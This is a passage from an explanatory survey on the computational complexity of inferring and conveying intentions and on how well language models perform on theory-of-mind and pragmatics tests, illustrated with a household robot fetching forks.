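The Sender problem stays intractable even with one goal of each kind, because the sender has to search through possible action sequences. A robot that can choose among ten moves at each step has 1,000 possible sequences of three moves and a trillion of twelve, and it has to work out what the person would conclude from each one. So for the problem to be tractable, the sequence also has to be short. Conventional phrases help because a robot that can treat "We're short of forks" as a single action has far fewer sequences to consider than one that has to invent a mime. In this model, conveying an intention is harder than inferring one, although researchers have studied it less.

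The tractability results depend on the strong assumptions that the receiver sees every relevant action and state, knows which goals are possible and knows how they affect behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that working out what is relevant may itself take a lot of computation. They also accept that their results don't cover situations in which part of the scene is hidden, such as when the person walks behind a door for a moment.

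### What is a dragonfruit?

The Receiver problem also assumes that the link between signals and goals stays fixed, whereas people often learn what a word means during the conversation. *Intractability of Bayesian belief-updating during communication* (van de Braak, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a friend who asks for "the dragonfruit". You don't know the word, so you ask whether they mean the orange fruit in the bowl. They answer, "no, the pink one". You know which fruit to pass, but you still have to decide what to remember. Perhaps all dragonfruits are pink, or only this one is, or the shape matters more than the colour.

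If the fruit has ten noticeable features and each may or may not be part of the word's meaning, the word has 1,024 possible meanings. Van de Braak and colleagues proved that leading models of how people update their beliefs about meaning are intractable, as are several versions of those models.

Inferring a whole vocabulary is even harder. Woensdregt, Spike and colleagues (2021), in *Why is scaling up models of language evolution hard?*, consider a toy language with 50 words and 25 things to talk about, in which each word may or may not apply to each thing. That allows about 1.9 × 10³⁷⁶ different vocabularies. Finding the most probable one is NP-hard even if the learner has observed only one use of a word. Children do learn languages, so something in these models must be wrong or missing. For example, children may never consider most of the possible meanings.

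### Asking instead of calculating

In the dragonfruit conversation, you also saved computation by asking a question instead of working out what your friend probably meant. The robot could do the same. Inferring 30 yes-or-no goals may mean considering over a billion combinations, but asking 30 questions would settle them with almost no computation. People probably wouldn't want a kitchen robot that asked that many questions, so the practical question is how much it should ask and how much it should infer.

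van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues (2020), in *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning*, studied this trade-off with simulated agents. Some agents resolved ambiguity by reasoning about each other, as in the rational speech act model. Others used a simple form of repair, which reduced the computational burden but made the conversations longer. How efficient repair was depended heavily on the details of the mechanism, so adding a "pardon?" to a robot won't necessarily save anything. If the robot first calculates which of many possible questions would be most informative, for example, it may use up what it hoped to save.

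Repair also depends on something other than the disputed words. In *Computational challenges in explaining communication*, simulated agents asked what a word meant either by pointing at a possible target or by using more words. Both kinds came to believe equally quickly that they understood each other, but the agents that couldn't point understood each other only at chance level. In the kitchen, asking "Do you mean the small ones?" is little help if the robot and the person mean different forks by "small". Holding up a fork avoids the problem, but not when the person is calling from another room.

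### Approximate answers

The proofs concern finding exact solutions, and a common reply is that neither people nor machines need exact solutions. A robot could examine a sample of goal combinations, or start with one guess and keep changing one goal at a time as long as the guess becomes more probable.

van Rooij and colleagues answer that approximation is often no easier. Computer scientists have proved for many NP-hard problems that no fast algorithm can guarantee a nearly correct answer either, unless P equals NP. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, direct the same argument at psychologists who use approximation to defend Bayesian models of the mind. A robot that changes one goal at a time, for instance, can get stuck on a combination that no single change improves, although a very different one is far more probable.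 Even a nearly optimal answer can be a bad one. If "turn the heat up" has a probability of 0.31 and "turn the heat down" has 0.30, a robot that picks the second has found an almost equally probable interpretation and may ruin the dinner.

Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that this answer is a conjecture for the Receiver problem itself. The proofs they could draw on concern more general problems, and a special case can be easier. In *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, Park and Darwiche (2011) studied the general task of finding the most probable values of some variables when others remain unknown, and showed that it is hard to approximate even in networks with a simple, tree-like structure. Their own approximation methods had no guarantees but gave accurate answers in many of their tests. *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks* (2010)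 shows that fast approximation with a small, guaranteed error is possible if each variable has few values and the connections between variables are simple enough. A household in which each action serves one or two goals might meet that condition, but one in which every glance could serve any of 30 goals would not.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Van Rooij and colleagues agree that approximation works in simulations, but they say it works because those inputs have some helpful property. They want researchers to find out what that property is instead of assuming that every situation has it. This is reasonable, especially for a robot tested in a tidy kitchen with four possible goals.

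Some evidence suggests that people take shortcuts when they infer intentions. In the experiment in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018), participants watched someone make items and inferred the person's goals. Full inverse planning matched their inferences less well as the tasks became more complex, whereas a model with limited rationality, which needed less computation, matched them equally well at every level of complexity. An intractable model may therefore be a poor description of what people do. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) makes the general argument that a theory of the mind is probably inadequate if it requires intractable computations. The experiment's result is more encouraging for engineers, because a robot that takes good shortcuts may do as well as a person.

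### P, NP and the fall of a hypothesis

All these hardness proofs depend on the unproved assumption that P, the class of yes-or-no problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time, differs from NP. If P equaled NP, the clique problem and thousands of others would have fast algorithms. The Receiver problem might still be hard, because an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP and possibly harder. Park and Darwiche's general problem belongs to a class that most researchers believe is harder than NP.

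On 26 October 2026, OpenAI refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis was that the worst cases of 3-SAT take exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all hold at once when each involves at most three yes-or-no variables. One condition might be "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays away". Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. The expression 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ means that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, n. A running time of 2 to the power of √n would qualify, for example, but it still outgrows every polynomial, so P versus NP remains open.

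The NP-hardness of the Receiver and Sender problems doesn't rely on the hypothesis, and neither does the result on vocabularies. Both assume only that P differs from NP. So do the findings that neither a clear signal nor a small number of communicative goals is enough for the receiver, and that a small number of goals isn't enough for the sender. The tractability results need neither assumption.

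Some finer results need a second assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. Roughly, this says that the clique problem stays hard for large guest lists even when the group sought is small. Van Rooij and colleagues use it to show, for example, that a receiver's task stays hard when there are many communicative goals, even if the action sequence is short. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption. The hypothesis's refutation doesn't disprove the assumption, but it removes one of the main reasons for believing it, so these results are less well supported than they were in 2011.

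None of this will make a robot faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm only starts to do better than trying every possibility at 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses or more, far more than would fit into any computer.

### Typical cases

Because the Receiver problem is NP-hard, every fast method for it must fail on some inputs if P differs from NP, but these inputs could all be as contrived as the goals that encode a guest list. Developers of language models train a network on an enormous number of human conversations and hope that it does well on similar ones, rather than trying to solve the problem for every input.

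*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, a 2024 paper again with van Rooij as first author, extends the complexity argument to training. It offers a proof that creating systems with human-like cognition is intractable, and concludes that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys". In the proof, an idealised engineer has as many examples of human behaviour as needed, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. The engineer must find a program that predicts the behaviour better than chance.

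Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that nothing in the proof is specific to human behaviour. The proof requires a method that can learn from any examples a fast program could generate, including scrambled data that no person would produce. Applied to photographs and their labels, the same steps would show that machines can't learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection, but neural networks have done this since 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

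Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular set of conditions hard to satisfy because satisfiability is hard in general. If every condition in the set involves at most two variables, a fast algorithm can solve it. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. For example, people who set tables usually bring forks, and a network may have a built-in tendency to learn such patterns.

This objection seems to defeat the 2024 proof, but it doesn't establish that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. It also doesn't undermine the 2011 results, because van Rooij and colleagues had already asked in which situations inferring intentions is easy. A trained network could exploit the conditions that make it easy without anyone having identified them. Its developers would then find it hard to predict when it will fail, for instance when someone is pursuing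 several other goals while trying to signal to the robot that the soup is for the neighbour.

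## How well do language models infer mental states and implied meaning?

Training on stories and conversations may teach a language model to work out what people believe, even though nobody programs it to. Researchers have mostly checked this with static tests, which ask questions about a finished story. Leading models now answer many of these questions as well as people do. Results are much more mixed on newer, interactive tests, in which a system has to act with or towards a partner.

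### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, tested GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, on questions about everyday social situations. It got 55 per cent right, more than 30 percentage points below people. It often mixed up the people in the situation. In one question, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracey's children, and the model has to say what Tracey will want to do next. GPT-3 answered "save up for a vacation", which is what Aubrey might want.

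The second test used stories like the one about Sally and Anne. GPT-3 correctly answered at least 90 per cent of the questions about where an object was, but at most 60 per cent of the questions about where a character thought it was. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Sap and colleagues concluded that building larger models was probably not the best way to give them social intelligence.

Larger models soon did better. The psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of them, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of training.

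In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) replied that small changes to such stories reversed the results. In one of Kosinski's tasks, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so they should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model still answered that the person expected chocolate. But Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, and the model that failed was a version of GPT-3, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025).

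Ullman argues that failures like this should count for more than a high average score. That makes sense for studying how a model reaches its answers, because a model that considered what the person could see would notice the transparent bag. But it would be too strict as a test of whether a model has any theory of mind, since adults also get some altered stories wrong.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story step by step to find out why models got it wrong. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stating such implications outright removes many of the errors. So at least part of the problem was poor common sense about containers, not about minds. The difference might not matter to the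 person dealing with the machine, since a robot with this weakness would still tell someone holding a glass jar of pasta what was in it.

In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, misdirection and indirect requests, and better on irony. On *ToMBench* (2024), which covers a wider range of abilities, GPT-4 scored lower than people overall (75 per cent against 86 per cent) but higher on the false-belief questions.

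### Why passing a familiar test proves little

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that false-belief tests and their answers are widely available online. A model may therefore have seen the test, or many like it, during training. Researchers call this contamination. It can inflate a score even if the model has never seen the exact story, because the stories follow a pattern. The rule "name the place where the object was at first" gives the right answer to every standard Sally-Anne story. It fails only if Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, so it would score 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of both versions.

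This rule still works when the names and objects change, but it can fail when the order of events changes. Sclar and colleagues generated stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move things in varying combinations, then searched for the ones that models found hardest. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites scores on these stories of 9 per cent for GPT-4o and 0 per cent for a large Llama model. Because the stories were selected for their difficulty, the scores show how badly the models could fail, not how often they would. Both models date from 2024.

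*MuSeToM* (2026) tests whether models can tell when sounds, smells and other cues, described in words, would change what a character believes. Models usually recognise when the evidence is sufficient, but they also tend to report a change of belief when it isn't. For example, the person in the kitchen might hear something clink in the dishwasher. It could be a fork or a spoon, so the person has little reason to stop believing that the forks are in the drawer. A robot that assumed the sound had changed the person's belief would think they already knew where the forks were and fail to mention it.

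The stories in *MuSeToM* are adapted from two older tests. Checks on a sample found no sign that models had memorised the originals, but the models could still have learned the general pattern. At the 2026 workshop whose papers Alon and colleagues edited, the psychologist Geoff Bird called on researchers to abandon inadequate tests.

### What small models learn from language

Companies rarely disclose what they train their models on, which makes contamination hard to detect. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, therefore tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. They used 12 stories written for an earlier study. For example, a character puts a book in a box, and someone else moves it to a basket, either while the character watches or without the character seeing. Each story had 16 versions, which also varied whether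 the text mentioned the box or the basket first.

Trott and colleagues gave language models a story ending in "John believes the book is in the…" and, rather than asking a question, compared the probabilities of "box" and "basket" as the next word. Whether John had seen the book being moved made a reliable difference in only 14 of the 41 models. The models chose the right word 56 per cent of the time on average, and the best of them 74.5 per cent of the time. The 613 people tested, who each read one story, were right 82.7 per cent of the time.

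Models with ten times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored about 8 percentage points higher. But the largest model in the main sample had only about 32 billion parameters, and none could reason step by step before choosing a word. The results are therefore a poor guide to what leading models can do. They are better evidence of how much a system can pick up just by learning which words tend to follow which.

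One such pattern involves the verb. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the…" than after "John looks for the book in the…" This makes sense, because people often say "thinks" when they suspect somebody is wrong. The effect was no larger in people than in some of the models, so word patterns could explain it. But whether John had seen the move affected people far more than it affected any of the models, so word patterns, at least as these models learn them, explain only part of how people follow a character's beliefs.

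### Irony, hints and "some"

If the robot drops all six forks and the person says "Well done", the robot needs to recognise irony. Tests of implied meaning usually put a remark like this in a short story and offer several interpretations of it. These tests can be hard to score because people disagree about the answers. In *ToMBench*, people got only 75.5 per cent right on questions in which a word such as "some" implies "not all".

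GPT-4's 2024 results on irony and indirect requests suggest that understanding a conventional hint in a written story, such as "Could you get the forks?", is no longer a serious obstacle. Judging what to say seems to be harder, since the models in Qi and colleagues' test did worst on communication.

People seem to interpret implied meaning partly with the same brain regions they use for theory of mind. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) examines whether something similar is true of language models. The study tested 48 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of questions about implied meaning. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other (correlation of 0.68).

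This could simply mean that better models are better at everything. To check, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested what best predicts how well a model interprets implied meaning. Its theory-of-mind score was a better predictor than its scores on two general language tests, one of grammar and one of whether one sentence follows from another. This makes a specific connection between theory of mind and interpreting implied meaning more likely, but two language tests are a narrow measure of general ability. For example, a model that keeps better track of details in a story would improve on both theory of mind and implied meaning, but hardly at all on grammar.

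The researchers also looked inside the models. Using a method from brain imaging, they identified units that respond differently to stories about mental states than to similar stories without them, then tested whether the same units also matter for implied meaning. They describe the combined evidence for shared mechanisms as suggestive, which seems about right.

### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

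Sahin and colleagues examined how two mid-sized models, with 14 and 27 billion parameters, solve false-belief stories. They studied attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The smaller model has 1,920 of them. In one story, Alice sees where an object is, then either looks away while it moves or keeps watching. The researchers copied one head's output from the version where she looks away into the version where she keeps watching, and measured how far this pushed the model towards the answer that fits a false belief. They repeated this for every head.

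One group of attention heads, in the middle layers, signals whether Alice's belief still matches the world. A second group, in later layers, uses this signal to retrieve either the old location or the new one. When the researchers changed the signal, the second group switched its attention from one location to the other.

The first group isn't specific to beliefs, though. It does the same job when a photograph is out of date because an object in the scene has moved. It is also active when the model reads code. In Python, "b = a.copy()" makes a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes, whereas "b = a" only gives the same list a second name, so any change appears under both names. The model has to tell an outdated copy from an up-to-date one, as it does with Alice's belief.

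Sahin and colleagues tested whether the signal was the same by extracting it from the photograph stories and adding it to the belief stories. It changed the model's preferred answer slightly more than the signal from the belief stories did. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. On code, for example, the signal from the belief stories had only 36 per cent of the effect of the signal from code. There may also be mechanisms specific to beliefs that the experiments didn't detect.

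People appear to work differently. One region of the human brain responds much more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. Sceptics could take this difference as evidence that the models lack a real theory of mind. But the models' result also counts against the sceptics' usual explanation, that models just repeat memorised stories, because a memorised story about Sally wouldn't help with Python. The models seem to use a general method for keeping track of outdated information. That would be enough to work out that the person still thinks the forks are in the drawer, but not why the person is annoyed to find only a corkscrew there.

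### Knowing what a partner knows, and using it

Suppose the robot can correctly answer "Where does she think the forks are?" but says nothing as she walks to the wrong drawer. Riemer and colleagues would say it has literal theory of mind, the ability to report what others believe, but lacks functional theory of mind, the ability to act on that information. Gu and colleagues found a similar gap in written stories, where models that correctly identified what a character knew often failed to predict what the character would do.

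*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu et al., 2026) measures both abilities on the same tasks. Two or more agents, all run by the same language model, have to rearrange objects in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can enter only certain rooms, and can send only a few messages. For instance, one agent might know which cabinet an object belongs on, while only another can reach it. At the end, the researchers check whether the objects are in the right places and ask each agent what another agent knows.

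An AI agent also wrote a harder set of tasks. Current models had failed 90 per cent of the examples it worked from, compared with 80 per cent of those used for the standard set.

| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: questions about knowledge | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: questions about knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39% | 28% | 7% | 63% |
| Gemini Flash | 43% | 28% | 4% | 43% |
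| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 18% | 3% | 44% |
| o3 | 13% | 34% | 5% | 53% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 5% | 6% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11% | 22% | 3% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3% | 0% | 8% | 37% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise the hard set, where the models answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly on average but none completed any task in all three of its attempts. They conclude that models can often state what their partners know without being able to use it. On the standard set, however, the seven models averaged 19 per cent on both tasks and questions, and both Gemini models did better at the tasks than at the questions. The hard set was developed from tasks that models had failed to complete, not questions they had failed to answer, so part of the gap on that set is to be expected. The figures for the last three models are also too low because some of their runs never finished and counted as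 failures.

The individual failures are more convincing than the averages. The researchers accepted a task only if the agents could complete it when they all had the private information, so the tasks weren't physically too difficult. They attributed 37 of the 40 failures they examined to poor coordination. In one, an agent sent the number of the right cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent kept asking its partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter.

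### Two players and four words

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler interactive test designed at Google, the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task (EAST). Two copies of the same model have to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. A Schelling point is a choice that people in this position settle on because it stands out and each expects the other to notice it. The banana game, in which strangers work out what a token on a box means, relies on a similar kind of agreement.

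Each player has a profession. In one game, the first player is a tailor, the second is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The right choice depends on what the players know about each other, and both players know which of three conditions applies.

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | stitches | it fits both professions |
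| Only the tailor | scalpel | it fits the only profession they both know |
| Neither player | bicycle | it has nothing to do with either profession |

In the second condition, the surgeon doesn't know that the other player is a tailor, and so has no reason to choose "fabric", or "stitches" as a compromise between their trades. But the surgeon does know that the other player has been told the surgeon's trade, which makes "scalpel" the obvious word. The tailor has to see this from the surgeon's side and choose "scalpel" too. "Stitches" would be the best word if both players knew each other's trades, so a tailor who chooses it hasn't accounted for what the surgeon doesn't know.

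Rocca and colleagues ran ten such pairs of professions under all three conditions. They also used three prompts, asking the model to give only the word, to think step by step, or to think about what each player knew. Each of the 14 models played 90 games, for a total of 1,260.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model among them, made the expected choice in nearly every game when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, it struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. Most of the other models succeeded in only 20 to 30 per cent of games in the second condition. In the third, they reached 10 to 30 per cent with the most helpful prompt and almost always failed with the other two prompts. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game in 16, about 6 per cent, so even the weaker models weren't just guessing.

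The models' main error was confusing private knowledge with mutual knowledge. In the second condition, for example, one tailor reasoned, contrary to the prompt, that the surgeon knew the tailor's profession. When neither player knew the other's profession, players tended to choose the word for their own. One tailor picked "fabric" because that material defined the profession, which doesn't help a partner who doesn't know the other player is a tailor. In many other games, the models correctly described what both players knew and still chose different words. These games are better evidence than the EnactToM averages that a model can report what players know but fail to use it.

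Rocca and colleagues didn't test any people, which they name as a task for future work. Human results matter most for the third condition, where the expected answer is debatable. "Bicycle" stands out because it is unrelated to the other words, but "stitches" also stands out because it is related to two of them. Without human results, we can't tell whether a model that chooses "stitches" has misunderstood the situation or is responding to a link that many people would notice too.

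Gemini 3.1 Pro also had two advantages. It generated the word lists, so its choices during the game may have matched its earlier judgments about which words belonged to which profession. It also judged the reasoning of all the models, including its own. This can't explain its whole success, because it had to choose different words from the same list depending on who knew what. But the test used only ten pairs of professions, and two of those pairs were a tailor and a surgeon with nearly the same words. Every model also played only against itself. Two copies of a model share the same habits, much as Chater argues that people share biases, so playing with a person would be a harder test.

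Of the other 13 models, one was a lightweight version of Gemini and the rest were open-weight models with at most 31 billion parameters. Their failures matter to anyone who wants to run a small model inside a household robot, but they are weak evidence about the limits of the largest models.

### Playing against an opponent

GPT-5 did well in a different kind of interactive test. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play two games against computer programs. In each of the first game's 150 rounds, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer adapts to what the employee seems to expect, so to play well, the employee has to consider how each choice will influence the employer.

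People averaged about 27 points per round and GPT-5 averaged 26.6, not a significant difference. Older and smaller models did worse. GPT-4.1 shirked in 95 per cent of rounds and averaged 18.5 points. When prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it averaged 27.8, about the same as people. It could evidently reason about the employer but didn't do so by default. Gemini 3.1 Pro in the third condition of EAST also had an ability it didn't use by default, as did models that could ask for clarification but rarely did.

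The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters in place of the usual names. The opponents reasoned at three depths. The simplest didn't try to anticipate the player, while the most sophisticated anticipated the player and also considered what the player expected. GPT-5 outscored people against all three. It did best against the most sophisticated opponent, whereas people did slightly worse as the opponents became more sophisticated.

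The comparison wasn't quite fair to people. They had three seconds per choice in rock-paper-scissors and four in the first game, while GPT-5 could reason at length. Its prompt also contained a record of the earlier rounds, which people had to remember. People thought they were playing against a person, but the opponents were programs that followed fixed rules. Discovering such a rule is an achievement, but it is closer to solving a puzzle than to understanding a guest who says "Sure" a little late. Still, the result shows that language models can do more than answer questions about other people's stories.

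### From one mind to a group

A social partner in a group also has to work out what the group will do, which may not follow from what each person wants. *GroupToM-Bench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 240 scenarios, each with a dialogue and a picture of the scene. Many questions had several correct options, and a model scored only if it chose all of them and no others, so guessing would score about 7 per cent.

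GPT-5 averaged 74 per cent on questions about what individuals believed, wanted and intended, compared with 90 per cent for people. On questions about the group, GPT-5 averaged 53 per cent and people 89 per cent. Predicting what the group would finally do was the hardest task for most of the 11 models. GPT-4o scored highest on it, with 49 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for people. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model on most of the other group questions, scored 48 per cent.

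The group scores for written answers are less certain than the others because GPT-5 graded those answers, including its own. Its grades had a correlation of 0.76 with those of human experts. But the questions about outcomes were multiple choice, so grading can't explain the poor results there. The experts deliberately chose situations in which adding up individual wishes gives the wrong answer, so the scores probably understate how well the models would do with ordinary groups. The largest models tested were from 2025 or earlier.

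Tang and colleagues found that models tend to expect groups to reach a sensible consensus. They miss cases such as the Abilene paradox, in which everyone agrees to something that nobody wants because each person thinks the others want it. For example, six guests might all privately want to go home but agree to another round of cards out of politeness. A robot that had correctly worked out what each guest wanted could still fetch their coats, wrongly expecting them to leave.

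## Does a social partner need a model of other minds, or intentions of its own?

The robot could also have avoided the mistake with the coats by ignoring what the guests wanted and waiting until somebody stood up. Researchers disagree about how much a social partner could do with no idea of what other people think. They also disagree about whether a machine without intentions of its own can communicate at all. The two disputes are separate. A poker program may estimate what its opponents believe without meaning anything by its bets, while a two-year-old who holds up a cup and says "more" probably does mean something, despite having only a hazy idea of what the listener knows.

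### The case for modelling the partner

Kopp and Krämer think that a conversational partner has to represent the other's mental states. Hardly anyone disputes their premise that speakers can neither control nor observe how listeners interpret them. They infer from it that a speaker has to estimate the listener's interpretation, and has to base the estimate on the listener's mental states because these shape the interpretation.

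The first inference is weaker than it looks, because a speaker could say whatever comes to mind and fix it if it goes wrong. Joint co-construction, Kopp and Krämer's other requirement, makes this easier, because partners who can test their guesses with little effort as they talk need to know less in advance. The second inference is also open to doubt, since a speaker might predict a listener's reaction well enough from habit.

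### Starting from one's own view

The psychologist Boaz Keysar argues that people often interpret others from their own perspective first and correct the result later, if at all. In an experiment by Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), participants hid a roll of tape in a paper bag, so they knew that their partner, the "director", couldn't tell what was in it. Both could also see a cassette tape. The director asked participants to move "the tape", which could only mean the cassette, but about 70 per cent of them tried to move the bag at least once during the experiment.

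These experiments made the wrong answer tempting. In an earlier one, the director asked for "the small candle" when only the listener could see the smallest candle, so the object hidden from the director fitted the words best. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) used hidden and shared objects that fitted equally well. From the earliest moments, their listeners favoured the object both people could see, although the hidden one still distracted them. So private knowledge interferes with people's interpretations, but they don't simply ignore what their partner can see. Keysar's account also needs some representation of the partner, since a listener needs a basis for correcting the first guess.

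### Falling into step

Pickering and Garrod (2004) propose in *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue* that partners understand each other mostly because they become alike. People find a word or sentence pattern easier to use after hearing it, so partners pick up each other's expressions, and with them each other's way of seeing the situation. In a 1987 experiment, pairs of players describing positions in a maze settled on a shared scheme, such as counting rows and columns, mostly without discussing it. On this account, people reason about what their partner knows mainly when this alignment breaks down.

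Alignment does not seem to be fully automatic, though. Branigan and colleagues (2011) found that people copied a computer's word for an object more often than a person's, and more often still if they believed the computer was a basic model. What people thought their partner could understand evidently affected how often they copied its words. Partners can also align on a phrase such as "the small forks" but mean different forks by it.

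### Seeing intentions, or finding them together

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher argues that in ordinary encounters we perceive other people's intentions directly in their movements, faces and surroundings, and theorise only when somebody puzzles us. In a study by Cavallo and colleagues (2016), observers who watched a hand reach for a bottle could tell better than chance whether the person was going to drink from it or pour. But very fast unconscious inference would produce the same result, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would distinguish it from direct perception. Gallagher's account also works better for intentions than for beliefs. Someone's walk may show that they are heading for the cutlery drawer, but it doesn't show that they are unaware the drawer is empty.

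De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) argue in *Participatory Sense-Making* that understanding arises in the interaction itself. For example, when two people meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side, neither wants the encounter to continue, but their movements keep it going.

An experiment by Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) shows how an interaction can produce a result that neither partner produces alone. Two blindfolded people in separate rooms each moved a cursor along a line and felt a touch when it met the partner's cursor, a fixed object, or a decoy that copied the partner's movements at a fixed distance. They had to click when they thought they had met the partner. About 66 per cent of clicks were correct and 23 per cent were on the decoy, even though a single contact with either was about equally likely to produce a click. The difference arose because people met their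 partner more often than the decoy. When the two cursors touched, both people felt it and turned back, so they met again, whereas someone who touched the decoy turned back alone because the partner had not felt the contact.

This is an elegant result, but finding a partner on a line is a long way from working out which forks somebody means.

### What senders do after a mistake

If modelling a partner takes too much computation for everyday talk, people may tailor their words with rules of thumb instead. *Recipient design in human communication* (Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a stranger with a foreign accent who asks Ann for directions. He hears the same short sentences whether she infers that he knows few rare English words or just has a habit of speaking that way to tourists.

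To separate these explanations, they analysed a game without words. Two players each have a token on a board of nine squares, but only the sender sees where both tokens should end up. The sender has five seconds to convey this by moving their own token. Senders typically paused on the receiver's target square. To show which way the receiver's token should point, they most often wiggled their own token between the target and a neighbouring square. The 23 pairs in the analysis succeeded in 72 per cent of rounds.

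If a receiver had chosen the wrong square, senders paused longer on the target next time. If both the square and the direction had been wrong, the pause didn't reliably change, but senders wiggled faster. A common cause of this double error was that the receiver took the neighbouring square for the target and so read the wiggle backwards. The faster wiggle fits this cause because it spends less time on the misleading square. A simple rule, "wrong square, so pause longer", would have led to longer pauses in both cases. Blokpoel and colleagues conclude that such rules can't explain the adjustments by themselves, but that senders would behave this way if they considered why the receiver had gone wrong.

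The reasoning is stronger than the data. The result for faster wiggles comes from 25 rounds. The typical pause, relative to the time spent on other squares, grew by about an eighth after a wrong square and about a tenth after a double error, so senders may have followed the rule in both cases, but less consistently after a double error. Blokpoel and colleagues also accept that more complicated rules could fit. Such rules would avoid the computational demands of perspective taking, but covering every combination of 30 cues would take more than a billion rules, which is similarly demanding.

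### What each account would have a designer build

Suppose the forks are in the dishwasher, and the person walks towards the drawer.

| Account | What the designer builds | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Kopp and Krämer | a model of what the person knows and wants, revised after each reaction | says where the forks are |
| Keysar | a fast interpreter that uses everything the robot knows, and a slower check that removes what the person can't know | says where the forks are, if the check finishes in time |
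| Pickering and Garrod | shared machinery for understanding and producing speech, plus routines for repair | waits for "Where are the forks?" and answers in the same words |
| Gallagher | good sensors, and training on people's movements in context | sees that the person wants something from the drawer and makes way |
| De Jaegher and Di Paolo | a fast loop between sensing and moving, tuned with a person taking part | notices the person hesitate at the drawer and moves with them towards the dishwasher |

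Only the first two robots can help before the person opens the drawer. A robot could also announce every object that had moved, but people wouldn't tolerate that for long. For forks, the other designs are good enough, because opening the wrong drawer wastes only a few seconds. They would be much worse if a guest with a nut allergy were reaching for the wrong sauce. So a partner needs a model of the other person's mind when a false belief would cause harm before anyone could correct it, but it can do without one in cases like the forks.

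The designer may not have to build a model of other minds by hand. The experiments on attention heads suggest that a language model can learn to track whether a character's belief is out of date without a built-in component for storing beliefs.

### Do the words mean anything?

Grice's conditions also support an argument that machines mean nothing by what they say. A speaker must have a communicative intention to mean something, and according to the argument, machines have none. Even if this is right, the words themselves could still have a meaning.

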